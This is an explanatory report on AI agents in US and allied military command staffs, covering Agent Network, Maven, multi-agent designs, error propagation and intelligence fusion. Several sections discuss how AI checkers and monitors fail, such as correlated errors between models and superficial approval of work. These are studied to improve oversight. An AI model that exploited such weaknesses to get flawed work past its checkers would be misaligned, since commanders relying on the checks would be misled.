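# AI agents in military command: intelligence, planning, logistics, cyber defence and training

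## What military AI agents are and where they are used

Military AI agents are programs that do staff work for a commander, such as reading intelligence reports, drafting plans, tracking supplies, monitoring computer networks and playing the enemy in exercises. Most run on large language models, the AI systems behind commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The Pentagon made agents a priority in January 2026, and in June it launched Agent Network, a project to have agents produce options for commanders. Officials present these agents as advisers. The commander still makes the decision, and the staff issues the order in the commander's name.

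### Agents, chatbots and weapons

An AI agent pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as databases, search or other programs. The U.S. Marine Corps gives a similar official definition in *United States Marines Corps Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence Workshop*, the order convening a March 2026 workshop. Under that definition, an agent has a generative AI model at its core, a memory and access to outside tools, which together allow it to plan and carry out a complex task "with minimal human intervention".

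Suppose an officer wants to know whether a bridge can carry a fuel convoy. A chatbot answers from what she typed and what the model learned in training, and she then looks up the bridge records herself. An agent can query the engineering database, fetch yesterday's drone images, compare the load limit with the weight of the trucks and return a finding. Both may use the same model, but the agent also has tools and runs in a loop, in which the software feeds each result back into the model to generate the next step.

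Like an agent, a fixed rule-based program works without supervision, but a programmer wrote all its steps beforehand. For instance, it might send an alert when the fuel in a depot falls below a set level. Engineers can read the rules and work out what the program will do with any input. An agent's model generates the steps during the task, so similar requests may lead to different searches and answers. This makes agents useful for work that nobody has reduced to rules, but also harder to test.

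In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task, pass results to one another and may check one another's work. An orchestrator, which may be an ordinary program or another agent, assigns the subtasks and combines the results.

A decision-support system is any technology that informs a person or recommends an action but leaves the formal decision to them. It can be a digital map, a spreadsheet or a multi-agent system. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without a further human decision. The same software could be part of either. An agent that ranks possible targets for an officer to consider is decision support, but it would become part of an autonomous weapon if engineers connected its ranking directly to a launcher.

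### From a report to an order

A commander cannot read every report or calculate every fuel load, so a command staff does this work. In the numbered system that US and other NATO forces use, section 2 (intelligence) describes the enemy and the terrain, section 3 (operations) turns the commander's aim into tasks for units, section 4 (supply) works out what the force can sustain, and section 6 (communications) keeps the headquarters connected to its units and its networks secure. Training may have its own section or fall to operations.

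A brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, might have a supply road that crosses a river. If a drone crew sees damage to the bridge, it files a report. AI agents already draft some reports of this kind. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said that an agent his team built for the White House's World Cup task force cut one reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The figure comes from Hetrick himself and doesn't measure accuracy.

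The brigade's intelligence section then compares the drone report with satellite images, patrol reports and intercepted radio traffic, because a shadow can look like a hole in a road. This is called intelligence fusion, and it is the main function of the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. If the damage is real, operations officers draft courses of action, such as repairing the bridge under guard, sending the convoy by a longer road, or fording the river at night. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental tool for this step. The Army Research Laboratory hopes it will cut planning from hours or days to seconds.

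Supply officers work out how much fuel, how many trucks and how much time each option needs. An AI system with access to maintenance, supply and deployment records could help by answering their questions. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom, speaking at the same conference as Hetrick, gave the example of asking which units will probably struggle to stay ready over the next 60 days. Communications officers check that radios will work along the longer road. The staff compares the options, often after playing each one through against an imagined enemy, and the commander picks one. Staff officers write the order, send it and watch whether events follow the plan. Months later the training staff may turn the episode into an exercise.

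Officers and companies have proposed agents for nearly every one of these steps except the commander's choice. Miller (2026), in *Marine Corps Base Quantico hosts Generative AI Workshop*, listed planning support, automated reports and synthetic training environments as the focus of the March workshop. If all the proposals were implemented, agents would draft the report on the bridge, weigh the sources and write the options before the commander began considering the matter.

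### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed the memorandum in which the Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy. ("Department of War" is the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025; a formal change of name would need an act of Congress.) Hegseth directed the department to become an "AI-first" force and named seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

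1. Swarm Forge, in which combat units and technology companies look for new ways of fighting with and against AI.
2. Agent Network, for agents in battle management and decision support.
3. Ender's Foundry, for AI-enabled simulation.
4. Open Arsenal, to shorten the path from technical intelligence to new weapons.
5. Project Grant, on deterrence, with the vaguest description of the seven: "dynamic pressure with interpretable results".
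6. GenAI.mil, which gives the whole workforce access to commercial AI models.
7. Enterprise Agents, a method for building agents for office work.

Each project has a single leader, who must show progress to senior officials every month. Hegseth set a six-month deadline for a first demonstration to users and ordered the projects' managers to track how fast they deploy. He also wanted the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and wanted contracts to permit "any lawful use" of them. He justified the timetable by writing that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. Hegseth thus accepted that some systems would reach users before they were well aligned.

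### Agent Network

The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026, two weeks before the six-month deadline. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, leads the project, according to the Department of War's release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its partners are Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command, the regional headquarters that direct US forces in the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Palantir supplies the command-and-control foundation, which Maven also uses. Lumbra, a smaller company run by military and intelligence veterans, supplies the orchestration technology.

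According to the department, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses are military decision-making and "predictive targeting". It also reports that officials want one common network so that units don't each have to build their own tools.

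The department has promised rigorous testing and oversight throughout development, and says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. By that description, Agent Network is not an autonomous weapon. But an agent could still pick one report out of thousands, mark a vehicle as a likely target and put it at the top of a list without "selecting" it in the official sense. The January memorandum gave the project a range "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The office in charge also uses the phrase "targeting agents".

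On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change follows an executive order of 29 September in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability, but the order gives the new term the same legal scope as the old one, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Programmes and contracts continue unchanged. Cameron Stanley, who ran the CDAO, leads the renamed office and still reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

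### How far along the systems are

Announcements of military AI tend to describe early designs and tools with a hundred thousand users in the same confident present tense. Four stages help to tell them apart. A proposal is a design or plan without users. In an experiment, developers or volunteers try a system in a laboratory, classroom or exercise. In a pilot, a limited number of people use it for real work under close monitoring. In routine use, units depend on it from day to day.

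GenAI.mil is in routine use, at least as a chat and document service. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, first with Google's Gemini, and added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. A dispute over contract terms kept out Anthropic's Claude. The models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, so most of the work is paperwork. On its CDAO history page, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office claims 1 million active users and nearly 40 million prompts. That is about 40 prompts per user, which suggests that many have tried the service more than they rely on it.

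Agents on the platform are at an earlier stage. In March 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Google's Gemini agents would start on unclassified networks and move to classified ones later (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026). Maven is the clearest case of routine use on classified networks. A senior official said that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

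Agent Network is somewhere between an experiment and a pilot, which makes it less mature than its launch might suggest. The CDAO says engineers will first establish a framework for agents and then deploy "initial targeting agents within the first year". If that year runs from the June announcement, the first of these agents may not reach a command until mid-2027.

The Marine Corps' work on agents for its own units is mostly experimental. Students at the Expeditionary Warfare School, which trains captains, built their own agents and used them in a planning exercise in February 2026, without extra staff or money, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction*. A separate fellowship, described in Air University's *Inaugural Marine Corps AI Fellowship Advances Workforce Applications*, gave Marines five months to split between research and field trials.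 The U.S. Marine Corps' *USMC GenAI Workshop Agenda* (2026) includes a talk by a staff sergeant of the 9th Communication Battalion on a project for network defenders. The service also scheduled a hackathon for late October, and its organisers hoped for products that units could deploy at once, according to MeriTalk's *Marine Corps to Host AI Hackathon Focused on GenAI.mil Agent Development*.

Army Cyber Command is a better example of a pilot. It started using agents for a few roles on the Army's networks in April 2026 and has been adding more. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that people still check all the agents' work and that his staff decides task by task what an agent may do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

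### The case for agents, and the worry

The argument for agents starts with the volume of material. Officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). If an analyst could read 300 pages a day, reading that much would take 20,000 analysts, more than any command has. Much of the text may be worthless, but a person or a machine has to look at it to find out.

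The other argument for agents is speed. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) complain that US operational plans take two years to write and are often out of date when published, while a war with China might not allow even two days for planning. They compare a force with agents to a chess player who makes three moves for each of the opponent's. Both write for Scale AI, which sells such systems and works on Thunderforge, a Pentagon planning project, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The comparison also holds only if the extra moves are good. Chess players can see the whole board, but a commander may have only a false report to go on, and making three moves based on it is worse than waiting.

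Officers who favour caution face a similar argument. The Marine Corps' August 2026 strategy for its ground forces keeps people in the chain of decision, but Washington Examiner's *Marines confronted with catch-22 over new AI with human control strategy* (2026) notes that opponents may not do the same, and that the side that waits for human judgement could be slower.

The main worry about agents is that one with no authority to give orders can still determine most of what goes into them. Suppose that, in the case of the damaged bridge, an agent leaves the ford off the list of options because an old survey gives the wrong depth. The commander chooses freely between the two remaining options. She never rejected the ford, but every record will show a human decision. A staff officer can make the same omission, but the commander knows him, can ask how he reached his list and has probably seen him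 make similar mistakes. When options arrive within seconds, there may also be no time to ask how they were chosen.

Official language about the human role is not settled either. Stanley, announcing Agent Network, spoke of human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". MeriTalk's report on the launch described people in "supervisory roles", and Tadross and Jonker anticipate a shift from humans "in the loop" to humans "on the loop". Those phrases usually mean that a person in the loop must approve each action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong.

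## How a group of agents works together, and how errors spread

The options that reach a commander may have passed through several agents. One might summarise a drone report on a damaged bridge, a second use the summary to work out travel times, and a third turn those times into courses of action. If the summary is wrong, the courses of action can still be clear and consistent, with nothing to show where the mistake came in. How often this happens depends on how engineers connect the agents and how each agent's work is checked.

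### The parts of a system

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents for Brazil's navy, army and air force. The researchers work at the Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica, the air force's engineering school. They haven't built a prototype of the design, which dates from September 2026, but it contains most of the parts such a system would need.

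A central orchestrator divides a task among specialist agents. If an officer asks whether a fuel convoy can reach a forward battalion by morning, it might assign one specialist to check the state of the bridge, and others to check the alternative roads, the fuel each road would take and the threats along it. The specialists may all run on the same language model and differ only in their instructions, data and tools. The orchestrator can also make the first mistake, because if it leaves a ford out of its list of subtasks, no specialist will examine it.

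The agents get current facts by retrieval: a program searches a database for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Braga and colleagues want a vetted store of doctrine and technical specifications, and connections to supply, maintenance and intelligence databases and to sensors such as radar. Each recommendation should include its sources so that an officer can check it. Retrieval makes a model less likely to invent an answer, but it can't correct errors in the documents. If an agent retrieves the old survey of the ford, it will give the wrong depth even though its citation is accurate.

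Tool permissions limit what each agent can open or change. In the Brazilian design, they depend on the type of work. Administrative agents may search supply and maintenance records fairly freely but can only write reports. Strategic agents may use intelligence to produce analyses for generals and the defence ministry. Operational agents may propose courses of action, which the commander must approve. Tactical agents may read a unit's live sensor data but can only raise alerts and make suggestions.

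Many designs also give agents a shared memory for intermediate results, a file or database that all of them can read and write. This saves them from repeating everything in messages, but it also spreads a wrong entry to every agent that reads it. Braga and colleagues propose a continuously updated summary of the situation, which could serve as shared memory, but they don't specify which agents may write to it or how to correct an entry.

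A checking agent reviews the others' work before it goes further. The proposal calls for checks between steps and continuous monitoring of whether the agents are still working on the authorised task. It doesn't assign the checks or the monitoring to a particular agent, or specify whether the checker should run on a different model from the agents it checks.

The activity log records every instruction and its source, which must be a person or system with authority in the chain of command. This requirement is partly a defence against malicious instructions passed between agents. Even a complete log may not show the cause of a failure, because the agent that produced the bad result may have copied the error from another agent. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes a language model trained to find the agent and the step at fault.

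The last part is the approval gate, where any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems must wait until a person accepts it. The design excludes offensive action by the agents themselves. However well people catch errors at the gate, an option that an agent dropped earlier, such as the ford, never reaches them and appears only in the log, if anywhere.

Braga and colleagues suggest testing a prototype in a simulated joint exercise. Testers would compare the system's speed with that of a human staff and its options with those of experts. They would also count the recommendations that come with complete evidence, the attacks that succeed, and the times officers override the agents. The override rate alone wouldn't show whether the officers were right to override them.

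### Central, chained and peer-to-peer arrangements

The Brazilian design is centralized, because the specialists report to one orchestrator, which has all the results and can compare them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the rate of errors in which an agent lost track of a fact established earlier. The rate was between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents and 8.3% for groups with an orchestrator. The weakness of the design is that everything depends on the orchestrator, which can become a bottleneck and can pass its own mistakes to every specialist.

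In a chain, each agent works on the previous agent's output. This suits work with a natural order, and an engineer can inspect each stage separately. However, an agent late in the chain may receive only a conclusion, without the evidence behind it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example from a forecasting task. The early agents passed on thin evidence, the later ones didn't check it, and the chain produced a confident probability.

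Peer-to-peer agents criticise each other's drafts without a central coordinator. One agent can correct another, and the group can continue if one of them fails. But criticism can also remove a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes another case, in which the group's pressure to agree suppressed a minority's better view. These are single cases, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

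Groups that cross organisational boundaries have further problems. A navy agent and an air force agent may hold different secrets and answer to different commanders. If the navy's agent withholds a submarine's position, it obeys its own commander but fails the joint task. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures of this kind, some of which can't occur in a group that shares one workspace and answers to one authority. The Brazilian proposal would connect agents from three services but leaves how they communicate to later work.

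Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how a false claim spreads through each arrangement of agents. They planted one false statement in a group, recorded after each round of messages which agents repeated or relied on it, and fitted a contagion model to the results.

| Arrangement | Chance that one agent passes the claim to another in a round | Share of agents relying on it at the end |
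|---|---|---|
| Central | 67% | 100% |
| Chained (layered) | 92% | 92% |
| Peer-to-peer | 37% | 98% |

Each agent has the least influence in the peer-to-peer arrangement, but the claim still reaches nearly everyone because agents hear it repeated by several peers. In the fitted model, an agent that hears the claim from one peer adopts it 37% of the time. If three peers repeat it, the chance that none of them persuades the agent is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or 25%, so the agent adopts it 75% of the time. The agent receives three messages that agree, even though all three peers may have got the claim from the same planted statement.

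Xie and colleagues also derive an early warning test. A false claim tends to grow at first if β × ρ is larger than δ, where β is the chance of passing the claim on, ρ measures how densely the agents are connected, and δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim. If five agents all read one another's messages, ρ is 4. With the fitted peer-to-peer values, β × ρ is then 1.48 and δ is only 0.025, so agents adopt the claim far faster than they drop it. The test is less useful for a strict one-way chain, where ρ is always zero even though the claim can still travel from the first agent to the last.

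The experimenters planted the false statement themselves, so their figures show what happens after an error enters a group, but not how often that occurs. They also built a filter that traces each claim back through the messages to its origin. With the filter on, the planted claim failed to take over in at least 89% of runs. This suggests that recording where each claim came from could help while the agents are working, as well as in a later investigation.

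### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%. So about four runs in ten contain at least one error, even though each step seems reliable. For 95% of runs to be free of errors, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

If a checker reviews every step and catches a share *c* of the errors, the chance that a step goes wrong unnoticed falls to 0.05 × (1 − *c*), and the chance of an error-free run of *n* steps is (1 − 0.05 × (1 − *c*))ⁿ.

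| Checker | Errors left per step | Error-free runs, 10 steps | Error-free runs, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 60% | 21% |
| Catches 20% of errors | 4% | 66% | 29% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 1% | 90% | 74% |

A checker that catches 80% of errors makes the ten-step task fairly dependable, but one that misses the same things the agents miss, and catches only 20%, barely helps. The diagram of the system would look the same in both cases.

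The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors at different steps are independent, and that a single error makes the whole run fail. It also assumes that the system corrects every error the checker catches and that the checker never rejects good work. The last assumption is optimistic, because a checker that wrongly rejected 5% of correct steps would raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of error-free ten-step runs, and officers might start to ignore it.

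Steps are rarely equally reliable. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, gives an example from the records of METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Uneven reliability can reduce the share of runs without errors even when the average reliability of the steps stays the same. If nine steps never fail and the tenth fails half the time, the average is 95%, but only 50% of runs are free of error.

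Dependence between steps can also raise the share of runs that are free of error. Suppose an agent fails at every step of one unusual task in twenty and never fails at the rest. Its average success rate is again 95% a step, but 95% of its runs are free of error. The 60% figure therefore only illustrates how errors accumulate, and engineers would need measurements from their own system before using such a number to approve it.

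The same calculation applies to agents that work side by side, if the final product needs all their results. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that, under similar assumptions, a group of *n* unchecked agents can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent. If each agent has a 5% error rate, a group of ten would fail 40% of the time, eight times the rate of a single agent. A hub that detects errors lowers this figure, as the checker does in a chain.

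### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A checker might catch few mistakes because its errors are correlated with those of the agent that drafted the plan. If both run on the same model or read the same faulty survey, the checker will tend to accept the same wrong answer. Using a model from another company helps less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports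 the same trend. Designers who use better models will see fewer mistakes, but a second good model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also had models grade other models. The graders gave too much credit to models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer. A checking agent in a headquarters could similarly approve another agent's mistake if it would have made the same one.

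*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates how many independent votes a panel of models is equivalent to. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of effective votes is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ), where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, the nine judges provided 2.18 effective votes. More judges would hardly help, because at that correlation the number cannot exceed about 2.6.

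The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in about one case in eleven, so a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than it seems. People disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, but the pattern also appears on questions with a settled answer.

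*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but counting votes couldn't identify which one.

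*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 recent models and found that the share of questions they all get wrong limits the accuracy of any method that chooses between their answers. That share was close to zero on multiple-choice questions but not on open-ended mathematics and programming. On one set of science questions, it was close to zero until the testers removed the answer options. Staff work is mostly open-ended, so multiple-choice tests may make a group of agents look safer than it is.

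These measurements show that an extra agent isn't automatically an independent check, but none of them gives the share of errors a military checker would catch, and the 20% in the calculation is only an example. The Pentagon's first agents on GenAI.mil use Google's Gemini. If a headquarters built both its planning agent and its checking agent on that model, the two would probably share many errors. Shared data can have the same effect, for example when two agents use the same intelligence report and it gets counted twice.

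### Measured failures of whole groups

These problems combine in complete systems. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of runs by seven multi-agent systems, mostly on programming, mathematics and general office tasks. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. They sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings: poorly designed tasks or roles, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of results.

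Some of the systems had checking agents, but their checks were often superficial. In one case a checker approved a chess program because the code compiled, although the program didn't follow the rules of chess. A military equivalent would be a checker that confirms an order has every required paragraph but misses that the convoy is too heavy for the bridge.

Cemri and Pan also tried to repair one of the software-writing systems. Clearer instructions for each role raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and a redesigned workflow raised it by 15.6, but many tasks still failed. The models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the failure rates are out of date. The list of failure types will probably stay relevant for longer, because a better model can still receive a vague task or stop too early.

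*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) uses the three headings to suggest placing checks on the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for calling the task finished. It adds that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) likewise warns that a group can fail in ways its members don't. For instance, a route agent might assume trucks refuel halfway while a supply agent assumes they don't. Each answer would pass a separate check, but the combined plan would leave the convoy short of fuel.

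The most systematic comparison of single agents and groups is by Kim, Gu and colleagues, who tested nine models alone and in four kinds of group on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all. Groups and single agents had the same tools and the same total limit on generated text. On average, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied widely between tasks. Success on financial analysis rose from 34.9% for single agents to 63.1% for groups with an orchestrator. On a planning task in the game *Minecraft*, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time and groups between 17.0% and 34.6%.

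The records of the runs suggest why. In the game, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the object. A group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. Their messages took up text that the agents could have used for the plan. Financial analysis was easier to divide among agents, because one could study company filings while others read the news or estimated the effect on operations.

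Kim, Gu and colleagues report that agents working independently "amplify" errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for groups with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra computing work that results from poor coordination, not the increase in failed tasks. By the researchers' measure of failed tasks, the ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent groups completed 37.0% of tasks, groups with an orchestrator 46.3% and single agents 46.6%. On average, then, groups with an orchestrator did better than independent groups but no better than single agents.

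All these experiments used civilian tasks, most of which had an answer the researchers could check. In a war, the correct answer may remain unknown for weeks, and an enemy may be hiding units or faking evidence. The percentages therefore don't apply to a military headquarters, but the mechanisms probably do, because military agents use the same commercial models, pass text to one another in the same ways and can likewise either divide a task or keep it whole.

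### When several agents do better

The gain in financial analysis shows that groups of agents can be useful, and some military staff tasks can also be split into independent parts. To assess a road, one agent can read engineering records while a second checks the weather and a third looks for enemy activity. The orchestrator needs only their findings. A timetable for moving 60 trucks over one bridge is harder to split, because each truck's place depends on those ahead of it. A single agent that can see the whole timetable may do better there.

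Groups also help more when a single agent is weak. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once one agent could complete about 45% of the tasks alone. This was among their better-supported findings, although the threshold comes from six sets of tasks and a fixed limit on text. A headquarters with computing power to spare might benefit from groups beyond that point. But as models improve, more tasks will pass the threshold and a single agent will often be enough.

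*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) sets out conditions under which voting and debate can also work. If there are many ways to be wrong, the wrong votes may be split among different answers, so the correct answer can win with less than half the votes. Debate helps when an agent can support its answer with an argument that the others can verify. They can verify a calculation of fuel use, for example, but usually not a judgement about what an enemy commander intends.

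The checker will add most if it works differently from the agents it checks. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) mentions a system that polls five language models and, when they split three to two, turns to a symbolic solver, a program that tests statements by formal logic. A headquarters could similarly use an ordinary program to add each truck's weight to that of its load and compare the total with the bridge's limit. Such a program won't repeat a language model's arithmetic errors, but it would still approve the crossing if the recorded limit dated from before the bridge was damaged. Someone would have to inspect the bridge again to catch that mistake.

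## Combining intelligence reports

A headquarters usually has several pieces of evidence about a place, and they rarely agree. Suppose a brigade wants to know whether the enemy has hidden a rocket launcher in a sawmill overlooking a bridge. It has a drone video, an intercepted radio call and a message from a villager. Combining these into one assessment is called intelligence fusion. Software can do much of this in seconds, but it can also present one villager's account as if it came from three witnesses, or display a record from years ago as if it were current.

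### From sensor to alert

| Step | In the sawmill example | Usual technology |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Store the video, the call and the message with their times and places | Ordinary databases and data feeds |
| Extraction | Find a long vehicle in the video and a place and date in the message | Image recognition for pictures, language models for text |
| Matching | Work out that "the mill" and a map reference are the same place | Database rules, with language models for unclear names |
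| Weighing | Decide how much each report should count | Analysts and statistical programs, sometimes language models |
| Stating confidence | Give the probability that the launcher is there | A formula, or wording from an analyst or language model |
| Alerting | Notify the commander if the probability passes 50% | An ordinary rule |

Collecting data is hard because many sensors store it in incompatible formats. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. The quotation comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

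To extract information from images, engineers train an image-recognition program on labelled pictures until it can mark a truck or a launcher in a new one. People still check the program's labels, but there are too many images for them to do the first pass alone. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Language models do similar work on text, and can find the place and date in a villager's message however it is worded.

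Matching errors are easy to overlook. If the software treats "the mill" and "the sawmill" as two places, the brigade may search for two launchers. If it confuses the sawmill with a flour mill across the river, it will count evidence about one building towards the other.

To weigh reports, NATO staffs traditionally grade the source from A to F and the information from 1 to 6. A reliable villager who only heard about the launcher from a cousin might get a good letter and a poor number. If an AI agent shortens his message to "local source reports launcher at sawmill", it omits both the grades and the fact that he heard it secondhand, so readers will trust the summary too much.

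### Two reports or one

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to change a probability when new evidence arrives. In odds form, it is:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting the report if the claim is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false.

Suppose the brigade starts with a 10% probability that the launcher is in the sawmill, or odds of 1/9 (one chance for, nine against). A villager would report a launcher 80% of the time if it were there and 20% of the time if it weren't, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 4. It raises the odds to 4/9, and the probability to 4/(4 + 9), or about 31%. If a second, equally reliable villager independently reports the launcher there, the odds become 16/9 and the probability 16/25, or 64%.

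Suppose the second report only repeats the first, which intelligence officers call circular reporting. It would have arrived whether or not the launcher was there, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 31%. If the agent counted it as independent evidence and the probability passed the 50% alert threshold, the commander would get a warning that the evidence doesn't justify.

| Reports received | Probability if all are independent | Probability if all repeat one source |
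|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 31% |
| 5 | 99% | 31% |

Agents that summarise one another can easily produce the error. One agent puts the villager's message into a daily report for the district. A second reads the daily report and writes in a threat assessment that the enemy has probably moved a launcher to the river. A third, asked about the sawmill, retrieves the message, the daily report and the assessment, and counts three documents that agree. Because each agent used different words, a program that looks for copied text won't find the repetition. The third agent would need to know where each claim came from, but the summaries no longer include that information.

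An agent can also make the opposite mistake. If two villagers saw the launcher separately and the agent treats their reports as duplicates, it will give 31% instead of the correct 64%, and the commander won't get an alert she should have had.

### Maven Smart System

Maven is the main system that US forces use for this work. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because its aircraft recorded far more than analysts could watch. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps then developed the present platform with several companies in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, described in CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*.

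Maven Smart System puts the feeds on one map. At Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. A user can select a vehicle that image recognition has marked and compare the time, distance and fuel involved in reaching it with different aircraft or missiles. The user can then order a strike and watch the result. Language models answer questions about the data and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Maven also has a tool for building assistants with access to a command's data, so agents can work inside it before Agent Network is available.

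An assessment of the exercises found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison measures speed and staffing, but not whether the smaller team would have noticed as many bad targets.

By March 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters that direct forces by region or function, was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). On 9 March Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a "program of record" by the end of September. That status gives Maven a separate line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan, as DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) explains. The ceiling on Palantir's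 Maven contract had risen from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025.

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, a former naval officer, told DefenseScoop that the services had no formal training for Maven because it wasn't yet a program of record. She worries that becoming one could slow innovation, because she thinks Maven grew so fast by having so little structure. The 2026 deadline seemed "aggressive" to her (*DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

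NATO has its own version, which its communications agency, NCIA, finished buying on 25 March 2025, according to the agency's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). A year later the system was running at the alliance's main military headquarters in Belgium and at a joint command in the Netherlands, and a command in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to get it that spring. Vice Admiral James Morley of the Norfolk command told Janes that he and his colleagues were only beginning to understand what it could do for them.

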